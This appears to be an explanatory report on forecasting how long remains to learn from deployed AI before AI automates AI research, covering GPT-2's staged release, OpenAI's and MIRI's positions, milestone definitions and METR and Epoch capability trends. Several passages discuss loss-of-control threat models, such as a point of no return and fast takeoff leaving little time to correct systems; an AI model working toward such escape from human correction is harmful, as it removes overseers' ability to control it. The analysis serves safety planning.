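# How Much Time Is Left to Learn from Deployed AI Before AI Can Automate AI Research

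## What iterative deployment is and what ends the time for it

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing increasingly capable AI systems one after another, so that developers and society can learn from each before the next arrives. Its best-known advocate is OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The practice rests on the common engineering intuition that people find a machine's flaws by using it, and that it is better to find them while the machine is still weak.

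Learning from deployed AI takes time. People have to use the system and notice what goes wrong, and the developer or a legislature has to respond before a much stronger system makes the lesson obsolete. One such round is a learning cycle. The number of cycles left depends on how long each one takes and on the available period, which is the time before AI crosses some threshold past which people can no longer learn this way. Estimates of the available period range from months to decades, partly because forecasters disagree about AI and partly because they have different thresholds in mind.

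### From GPT-2 to the "continuous world"

An early example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. On familiar subjects, about half of its attempts were reasonable, but it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would release only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse.

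In May 2019 OpenAI replaced the refusal with what it called staged release. It would publish a family of models from small to large and pause after each, so that people could examine the model, debate its implications and see the effects of the last release. The first model had 124 million parameters, which MIT Technology Review noted was only 8% of the full size. A model with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November, with about three months between releases.

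The pauses between releases gave researchers time to study GPT-2. By August, OpenAI had results from two Cornell University researchers who showed people news articles that GPT-2 had written and a person had selected, as a propagandist might. In one group, 72% judged the articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Detection software identified machine-written text with an accuracy in the low to mid 90s, but OpenAI thought a detector would need at least 99.9% to work. By November, the Cornell team had compared models of different sizes. Readers gave the 355-million-parameter model a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The last increase was so small that OpenAI became more inclined to release the full model. Another partner had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had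 seen no strong evidence of misuse.

So a measurement at one stage changed a decision at the next, which is how iterative deployment is meant to work. Two features of the case limit what it proves. First, the full model existed from the start, so outside partners could study the model that OpenAI was deciding whether to release. Normally, the next system does not exist yet while people are learning from the current one. Second, OpenAI could pause only its own releases. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and by November others had released larger models.

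In February 2023 OpenAI made the approach a general policy in its plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems generally smarter than humans. It argued that a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one, and that deploying weaker versions first would reduce the number of situations in which the world has only one chance to get things right. It also wrote that experts had mostly been wrong about AI so far, which made it very hard to plan without trying things out.

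OpenAI's 2023 statement argued for gradual release, with two qualifications that bear on how long it can last. OpenAI wrote that it would significantly change its plans if the harms of deployment came to outweigh the benefits. It also treated AI that can speed up science, including the science of AI, as a special case, because such a system could bring major changes surprisingly quickly. Even if the transition began slowly, OpenAI thought its final stages would probably be fast.

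OpenAI published the theory behind the policy in 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company used to picture AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. In that discontinuous world, developers learn little from today's systems about how to make AGI safe, and can only practice by treating weak systems with far more caution than they need. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this continuous view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

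OpenAI gave its withholding of GPT-2 as an example of the older thinking. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at the company who helped write the May 2019 update, disagreed. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports his reply that GPT-2's gradual release had already been iterative. The record mostly favours Brundage. OpenAI's flat refusal lasted three months, and it spent the next six releasing the model in stages, with the stated purpose of learning between them. If GPT-2 was a case of iterative deployment, then the practice is compatible with long pauses and with holding models back, and the word "iterative" does not imply that releases should come quickly.

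OpenAI's newest position includes some of the older caution. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the proposal as requiring developers to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

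### What the time is for

OpenAI has said that gradual deployment should bring three benefits. Developers learn how their systems fail and how people misuse them, which laboratory tests reveal only in part. Society adapts as people gain first-hand experience of the technology and the economy adjusts to it. Governments get time to make rules while the stakes are still fairly low.

Measured results, adaptation and rules do not arrive at the same speed, and GPT-2 gives a rough idea of the order. Nine months were enough for measured results on credibility, misuse and detection, and for a little adaptation among specialists. The company Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington took up staged release for their own models. Rules took longer. OpenAI testified in Congress in June 2019 and joined a project on publication norms with the Partnership on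 AI, a body that brings AI organisations together, but that project was still running when the last model came out. GPT-2 was too weak to put any legislature under pressure, so the lack of a law doesn't show much. Still, a period long enough to fix a model can easily be too short to regulate an industry, so anyone who calls the period "enough" should say for which purpose.

All of this learning also presupposes that somebody survives the mistake and can correct it. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* presses the point hard. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, though the essay gives one author's view and not the institute's. If an experiment will probably kill everyone, the author argues, scientific honesty does not oblige anyone to run it. OpenAI would presumably agree; the dispute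 is over how close the next system is to being an experiment of that sort. (A further dispute, over whether lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones, OpenAI half concedes when it calls such lessons "useful but not definitive".)

### Continuous does not mean slow

The MIRI essay mainly objects to how OpenAI's theory uses the word "continuous". AI forecasters call progress continuous when new results fall where the past trend would have predicted. Continuous progress is therefore predictable, but it can still be fast, because a smooth trend can be steep. Yet OpenAI takes comfort from continuity as if it meant slow and gradual, while also expecting AGI's transformative impact to begin within a few years and the world after it to differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s. The essay notes that being able to predict an upheaval does not make it safe.

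The essay slightly overstates OpenAI's prediction when it describes it as centuries of change in a few years. OpenAI wrote that the impact would *start* within a few years and gave no date for its completion. The essay's central criticism still holds. Continuity guarantees that there will be intermediate systems to learn from, but not how long anyone will have with each of them.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind safety researchers Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume that general AI capability will not make large jumps as long as the inputs to it rise fairly gradually. This assumption, which they call approximate continuity, lets them test their methods step by step and prepare only for the next few steps. But they do not assume any limit to the rate of progress in calendar time. They find it plausible that AI will automate research and development,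 that this will produce more and better AI, and that the loop will leave "very little calendar time in which to notice and react". They therefore favour safety measures that a developer can apply at short notice to the training methods already in use, and they expect AI to take over more of the safety work.

Simple arithmetic shows how both halves of their position can be true. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, and for the largest models it grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024. Algorithmic progress is the gain from better methods, which halved the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Effective compute is the product of these two inputs, and at those historical rates it grows by 4 × 2<sup>12/8</sup>, or about elevenfold, each year. Researchers usually measure the resulting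 performance with benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems on which they score models.

If safety researchers want to study one new system for every tenfold rise in effective compute, they have about eleven months with each at the historical rates. If automated research made progress ten times as fast (an invented figure), they would have about five weeks with each, though the same systems would appear in the same order and without any jumps. Shah and colleagues' assumption of continuity holds in both cases, but a plan that needs six months per system works only in the first.

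### Why AI research is the usual end point

Most discussions of the time available for iterative deployment end it when AI can do AI research. AI systems improve today because people choose experiments, write the code with a great deal of help from AI, run the experiments on a limited number of computers and interpret the results. As long as people are needed for some of this work, their numbers and working hours limit how fast it can go. Once AI can do every part, a company can run many copies around the clock to build a better AI, which then takes over the research. This cycle can continue without waiting for users to complain or for a public inquiry to finish. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, identifies the speed-up of AI research by AI as the indicator most relevant to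 sudden gains in capability.

The loop might also slow down, because the easiest ideas are found first and experiments need computing power however good the researcher is. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation by the forecasting group that wrote the scenario "AI 2027", compares how fast new ideas become harder to find with how fast AI improves at research taste, meaning the judgement to choose good research directions and experiments and to learn from the results. The group simulated what would happen after full automation if only taste kept improving. With the median settings, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took 20% longer than the one before, but in 38% of the simulations the doublings came faster and faster. These figures date from December 2025, and the group has since concluded that its model underestimated how soon AI would speed up research. Even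 so, they give anyone planning around deployment a reason to prepare for very fast change after research is automated without assuming it will happen.

Learning from deployment also requires that people outside the company get to use the system, but an AI that can do AI research is worth most to its owner inside the company. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might deploy some future systems only to trusted users, or release tools that an AI had developed instead of the AI itself. The public could then be learning from one generation of systems while the company used a later one to do AI research.

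Shah and colleagues expect that AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the intellectual work on AI safety. Learning would continue, but people would mostly check results they had not produced, and would have to make decisions quickly. One could still call this iterative deployment, but it is quite different from what OpenAI described in 2023, when people, policymakers and institutions were the ones who needed time to understand what was happening.

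### The thresholds in order

"AI that can do AI research" is still too vague to put a date on. The AI Futures Project has defined it most carefully, and other forecasters now use its terms. The table lists five end points in the order people usually expect them. The plain wording for the coder follows *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), and the wording for the next two end points follows *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The exact tests come from the December 2025 model. The Industrial Revolution yardstick is the one the researcher Ajeya Cotra used in a 2020 forecast. The last entry comes from *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a survey of how people have recently changed their minds about timelines.

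| End point | In plain words | Exact test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | On 5% of the company's compute, the AI alone keeps the work going as fast as the human coders alone would |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI | On 1% of the compute, it matches the research taste of a staff who are all as good as the company's best researcher; it also passes the AC test |
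| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | It beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |
| Economic transformation | AI changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did | None agreed |
| Point of no return | Human decisions can no longer change, for practical purposes, how things turn out | None |

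The first two tests are weaker than they sound. A company with an Automated Coder may well keep its engineers, because engineers working with the AI can still outdo the AI alone. The test is only whether the company would miss the AI more than the engineers. The Automated Coder differs from the Superhuman AI Researcher in taste. It runs experiments quickly but leaves people to decide which ones are worth running. As long as people make that decision, they remain involved in the process and see what the systems do. A company with a Superhuman AI Researcher no longer needs people in that role.

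TED-AI can also do the rest of white-collar work. A system qualifies if it could do the work given the resources, even if no employer has adopted it, so TED-AI could exist for years in an economy that looks much as it did before. Economic transformation also requires adoption, along with factories, permits and many other things besides software.

The point of no return is the hardest of the five end points to place in time. Mowshowitz expects people to gradually lose the ability to change course, but still finds it useful to speak of a point. It need not come last, because a society could in principle lose control of AI soon after automated research begins and well before the effects appear in the economy. It matters most of the five, but it is the least suited to planning because, unlike with the others, nobody could run a test to show that it had been reached.

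Because the period has so many possible end points, two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether it is short. Suppose two officials both expect an Automated Coder next year, a Superhuman AI Researcher the year after, TED-AI a year later and economic transformation fifteen years after that. The official who works on safety testing of new models counts to the Superhuman AI Researcher and says two years are left, while the one who works on retraining and pensions counts to the transformation and says eighteen.

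Something like this happens in real surveys. In 2023 a large group of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of human occupations. Sarma and colleagues explain the 69-year gap by saying that the later milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability. That explanation probably makes the answers look more consistent than they were. As AI Futures Project quotes it, the question was when all occupations would become "fully automatable", which is also about capability, and a machine that is better at every task should be able to do every job. Some of the gap must come from the wording. Sarma and colleagues report that different framings of the same milestone can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years.

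Sarma and colleagues also note that differing definitions do not explain all the disagreement about timing and risk. People with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Agreeing on one end point removes only the disagreements that come from using different definitions.

The Superhuman AI Researcher is the best single milestone for marking the end of the time for iterative deployment. An Automated Coder speeds up the arrival of new systems, but people still choose the direction of research. By the time of economic transformation, the period of rapid AI progress may be long over. The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone best fits the aim of finding and fixing failures. Someone who cares mainly about jobs and schools has reason to choose a later milestone, since society can keep adapting after AI research is automated, provided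 that later systems are safe and the change is slow enough to adapt to.

### Timeline and takeoff

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a threshold. Takeoff is the period between an early threshold, such as automated coding, and AI far beyond human ability. Someone with a short timeline can expect a fast takeoff, a slow one or none.

In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, published on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that a decade ago, people who worried about AI and people who did not disagreed mainly about timelines. The worried side expected AGI in perhaps twenty years, and the other side in more than a hundred. Today even relatively unworried people often expect something they call AGI within five or ten years. Cotra suspects that many of them also expect a very long wait after that before AI transforms the physical world, and that the two sides now disagree about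 the length of that wait.

Cotra asks everyone to suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and then to estimate how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields will make in each calendar year. Three views start from that date and give different answers. On the fast view, AI improves itself for some months while physical technology barely moves, and then delivers centuries' worth of inventions in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the loop of AI improving AI cannot close until machines also do the physical work of building chips and everything else AI runs on, and the world becomes unrecognisable over years. Many sceptics expect AI to speed research up modestly, or only to keep it from stagnating.

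The "slow" view in this scheme is slow only by comparison, since under it the world still goes from automated science to something like science fiction within years. Experts who expect a slow takeoff are therefore not predicting a few quiet decades, which is the sceptics' position.

Loose use of "AGI" makes takeoff look longer than it is. Cotra observes that people with the shortest timelines, a year or two, are disproportionately likely to be forecasting a mild version of AGI. Measuring takeoff from this earlier threshold to the same endpoint makes it look longer, even though nothing about AI has changed. A claim that takeoff will last ten years therefore means little unless the speaker says which threshold marks the start.

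A slow takeoff would give people more time to learn after the threshold, with very capable systems in use and available for study. If takeoff is fast, people must learn whatever they are going to learn from deployment before the threshold, however distant it is. Cotra thinks that slower takeoff probably goes with a longer timeline. The AI Futures Project's simulations also suggest this, because when automation speeds up research a great deal before the threshold, it tends to do so afterward as well. Some argue the opposite, that an early start makes takeoff slower. If Cotra is right, a short period before the threshold is more likely to be followed by a fast takeoff, which would leave little time to learn afterward.

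## Extrapolating capability trends

The simplest way to estimate the available period is to plot AI capability over time, fit a line, and find the date when it reaches a chosen threshold. This method needs no theory of how AI research works, but it needs a scale that suits both weak and strong models, which ordinary benchmarks do not provide. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024, every leading model has scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can hardly score higher, and the trend in scores can no longer be extrapolated.

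Forecasters therefore rely mostly on two measures that cover a wider range of ability, the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index. The time horizon is more useful for predicting dates because it is measured in hours of skilled human work, a unit that is meaningful outside the test.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests AI models. It rates the difficulty of a task by how long the task takes a person. For most of its tasks, it hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience, gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and averages the times of those who succeed. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. The AI attempts each task six times, and reviewers check for cheating.

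METR next fits a curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. If *t* is the time a task takes a person, the curve gives the AI's chance of success as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>)

where β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is shorter because the AI has to be more reliable.

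A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long a model can work alone. An AI is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. Its chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a measured horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

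### From seven months to less than four

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, when GPT-2 managed tasks of about two seconds. By Lee's figures, GPT-4 reached four minutes in March 2023 and o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024. o1 was OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers.

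Signs of a faster pace appeared within months. In August 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. In January 2026 METR revised its measurements, expanding its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-testing 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, the same as before. But the revision shortened the estimate for the period since 2023 from 165 days to 131, and the estimate for the period since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

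Some of that change came from the choice of tasks. On the new set, two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower than before, while GPT-5 scored 55% higher, which made the line between them steeper. As a result, progress since 2023 appeared about 20% faster when measured on the same models. METR thinks the new tasks likely have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

Forecasters adopted the faster pace anyway. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's results on a new set that includes much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can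 finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is even shorter, at about 3.6 months. Task length rose from 40 minutes in December 2024 to 40 hours in November 2026, a sixtyfold increase that implies a similar doubling time of roughly four months.

The old trend, in which time horizons doubled every seven months, implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. In January, when the best model's horizon was about five hours, Cotra guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Within weeks Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours, and by November the best models had reached roughly 40. Forecasting with a seven-month doubling time therefore now means predicting that progress on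 software tasks will slow down.

METR's curve assumes that a tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped that assumption, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed that easier stretch between GPT-4 and o1, so a trend line that starts in 2023 overstates their early improvement. The easier stretch can't explain the growth since o1, all of which is above 30 minutes.

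### Turning a doubling time into a date

If the doubling time stays constant, the time left is

time left = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(target horizon ÷ present horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the present horizon and the target. Suppose the best model has a horizon of 16 hours, the longest METR thought its January 2026 tasks could measure reliably. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so a working month is about 167. Going from 16 hours to 167 is a 10.4-fold increase, or 3.4 doublings, which takes about 14 months if each doubling takes four months.

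| Target horizon | Doublings from 16 hours | Time left at a 4-month doubling | Time left at a 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |
| Three years (6,000 hours) | 8.6 | 34 months | 60 months |

The estimate depends most on the choice of target. Changing the target from one month to one year roughly doubles the time left at any doubling time, while lengthening the doubling time from four months to seven multiplies it by 1.75. The present horizon matters less, because a factor-of-two error in it shifts the estimate by only one doubling time. With the newest figures, a 40-hour horizon and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the formula gives about 7 months to the one-month target and 20 months to the one-year target. Counting from November 2026, that means the middle of 2027 and the middle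 of 2028.

### No agreed target

The target horizon is also the input with the least evidence. METR can measure a model's horizon, but no experiment has established how long a horizon AI would need to automate a company's coding, let alone its research. Lifland and colleagues call this a huge weakness of the method and doubt that any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

Their doubt makes sense because, over several years, a software engineer remembers why colleagues built things as they did, notices when an old decision has started to cause trouble, and changes plans. People have no obvious task length at which this ability runs out. If an AI has to match it, even a ten-year horizon might fall short, and a trend with a constant doubling time would never reach the threshold. But companies also complete long projects by dividing them among people who know little about the whole.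 If AI can both divide the work and do the pieces, a horizon of a month or less could be enough.

Kokotajlo's own estimate shows how much depends on judgement. In early 2026 Kokotajlo cut the horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 was so impressive. At a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. (Kokotajlo's requirement is for an 80% horizon, so a forecaster has to start from the present 80% horizon too. Starting from the longer 50% figure would make the wait look too short.)

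### When the tests run out of long tasks

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. By early 2026 it didn't have enough hard tasks. Its January set had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. The hardest took about 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that the tasks behind the original calculation had mostly taken people eight hours or less.

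For Opus 4.6, METR's 95% confidence interval ran from about 5 hours to 66 hours. At a four-month doubling time, going from the lower figure to the upper one would take almost 15 months. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 hours or 20 hours. More long tasks would help, but METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Few experienced programmers can take a month off work to do it.

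METR's November 2026 task set includes much longer tasks, but most of its human times are estimates. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's earlier results while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

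A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the current pace. That is tolerable in a forecast of several years but serious in one of seven months. ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias, which is that METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks. Those people would have finished faster than average, so METR would have underestimated how long the hard tasks usually take, and the horizon would be growing faster than measured.

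### Has progress sped up?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives a second view of the pace. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, computes it from many benchmarks. A plain average would not work, because different models have taken different tests and some tests are much harder than others. Epoch instead borrows a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which applies the method to mathematics, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

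*p* = σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped function that equals one half when ability and difficulty match. Epoch then rescales ability so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the main index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. An ECI point has no meaning outside the scale, and nobody knows what score would indicate that AI can automate AI research. The index is therefore better for checking whether progress has sped up or slowed down than for predicting when AI will reach that point.

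Epoch ran that check in April 2026 on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each. The slowest-growing was a single straight line. Another used separate straight lines for reasoning models and the rest. Several curved upwards, the most extreme being a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date.

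A flexible curve can always fit the past, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted data they had not seen. It fitted each curve to the early models, measured the error in its predictions for models released in the next six months, then added one more model to the early group and repeated the process. Other curves beat the single straight line on three of the four measures, and the pair of lines did best overall. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in ability, and progress since then has been two to three times as fast as among non-reasoning models. The result held when Epoch selected the models in other ways, such as counting only the main numbered releases of three companies.

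WeirdML was the only measure that showed no sign of acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused on training models for such conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. Epoch points out that the other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics problems, whose answers a computer can check. Companies improve models on such problems through reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error with a reward for success. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that can't be checked automatically.

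### Where the trend might bend

The pair of lines is fairly reassuring for anyone who wants to extrapolate, since it means the doubling time shortened once and then held steady. But several upward-bending curves predicted almost as well, and Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate. The resulting forecasts barely differ over six months but differ enormously over several years.

At a constant four-month doubling time, the one-year target is 28 months away. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the wait falls to 21 months. Every horizon, however long, would then arrive within 40 months, because the shrinking doubling times add up to a finite total. If each doubling takes 10% more time, the wait grows to 38 months. Lifland and colleagues report that people disagree strongly about how far the trend should bend upwards, which can make their predictions differ vastly.

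One argument for a slowdown is that companies could raise their spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of the cost of training, but can't keep doing so once it is a large part. Total spending on computing can't grow at its recent rate forever either. On this view, the pace since 2024 was temporary, and the doubling time should lengthen back towards seven months. Some people expected this to begin in 2026, but the doubling time was 3.6 months in November, so the slowdown has not appeared yet.

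METR has likewise seen no sign of slowing, and it warns against predicting where a levelling-off curve will end from its early part, because small differences in the data produce very different ceilings. The main reason to expect faster growth is that AI now helps to build AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far this has gone at one company. The more elaborate forecasts feed the resulting speed-up back into the trend, while a simple extrapolation includes it only to the extent that it has already made the trend steeper.

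### Tidy tasks and real work

Even a perfect forecast of METR's time horizon would apply only to the kind of task METR uses. These tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR compares the people doing them to new hires or freelancers, who lack an established employee's background. It warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's daily work. It also found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

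A forecaster could adjust for the difference between tidy and messy work if it were a fixed factor. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) tried to measure the difference using figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their employees' use of AI. At 80% success, the horizons others had extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as the horizon for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. Faisal gives Naam's real-work horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

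A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which at four months each would add 20 months to any date read off METR's trend. Naam argues that the gap is also widening. If so, the doubling time for real work is longer, and the delay would keep growing.

These ratios probably overstate the problem. Naam compares real work with horizons extrapolated from ECI scores, not with horizons METR measured. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to jobs that no AI could finish, such as a request that depends on a file the model can't open. If one job in five is like that, the 80% horizon is zero however able the model is. Naam discusses this objection. Still, OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on the tasks its employees give them than on METR's original ones, so the gap exists even if its size is uncertain.

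METR's November 2026 tests included some tasks that depend on judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But according to Faisal, METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. There are too few tasks of this kind to fit a trend.

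Epoch tested models on jobs its own staff do, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather background and use tools, and people graded the results by the standard they apply to colleagues. AI had failed every task in an earlier trial by the Epoch researcher Anson Ho. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the first round of the larger test in October 2026, each averaging 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gave the results for six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. None of the six, including the two that top the ECI, met the standard for an Epoch employee.

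So a model can lead the index and still fall short of an ordinary employee, which is a good reason not to treat an ECI trend as a trend in usefulness. However, the test covers only one employer, and a model can miss the standard while doing most of what the graders asked for, as the 65% average shows.

For estimating the available period, the most important of these shortfalls is probably the one METR found in designing evaluations. Deciding what a new test should measure takes research taste, which an Automated Coder need not have. Companies also find it harder to train models for such work by reinforcement learning, because success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction. METR's trend is therefore fairly useful for forecasting when AI will be able to write the code for an experiment, but much less useful for forecasting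 when a company could let it decide which experiments to run.

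## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Extrapolating from past progress works only while the causes of that progress stay the same, and AI now does part of the work of building better AI. To predict how much this will change the rate of progress, forecasters need to know how much AI already speeds up research. Estimates from 2026 range from less than 1.5 times to 12 times, largely because they measure different things.

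### From faster tasks to faster progress

Time saved on a task is what a person notices when a script that used to take a day takes an hour. Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers work across their whole job. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post about Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, defines a fourfold uplift as one that leaves Anthropic as well off as it would be with no AI and technical staff who did four hours' work in every hour, in meetings as well as in code. The pace of progress is how fast AI capability rises, as a multiple of its earlier rate.

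A large saving on tasks can shrink to a small change in the pace of progress. Suppose AI makes a researcher ten times as fast at coding, which used to fill half the working day. If everything else takes as long as before, the same work now takes 55% of the time, so the researcher is only 1.8 times as fast overall. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt that allows for this:

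speed of software research = (labour uplift)<sup>0.55</sup> × (increase in compute for experiments)<sup>0.45</sup>

Better software is only one source of better AI, because companies also train each new model on more computers. At the historical rates given earlier, training compute doubled twice a year and better algorithms added the equivalent of another 1.5 doublings, for a total of 3.5. If compute grew no faster, raising the total to seven a year would require five doublings from algorithms, which is 3.3 times their old rate. By Greenblatt's formula, that takes a labour uplift of about nine if compute for experiments keeps growing at its old rate.

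Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a similar figure with slightly different assumptions. Software research would have to go two to three times as fast, which would require a labour uplift of four to nine. But faster research uses up the easy ideas faster, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra thinks the necessary uplift may be about ten after several months of accelerated progress, though it could be much more or less.

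### Asking people how much faster they are

The simplest way to measure how much AI speeds people up is to ask them, but their answers can be badly wrong. In a randomised trial in 2025, METR allowed open-source developers to use AI on some of their tasks and not on others. Kwa recounts that the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had slowed them down by about 20% on average.

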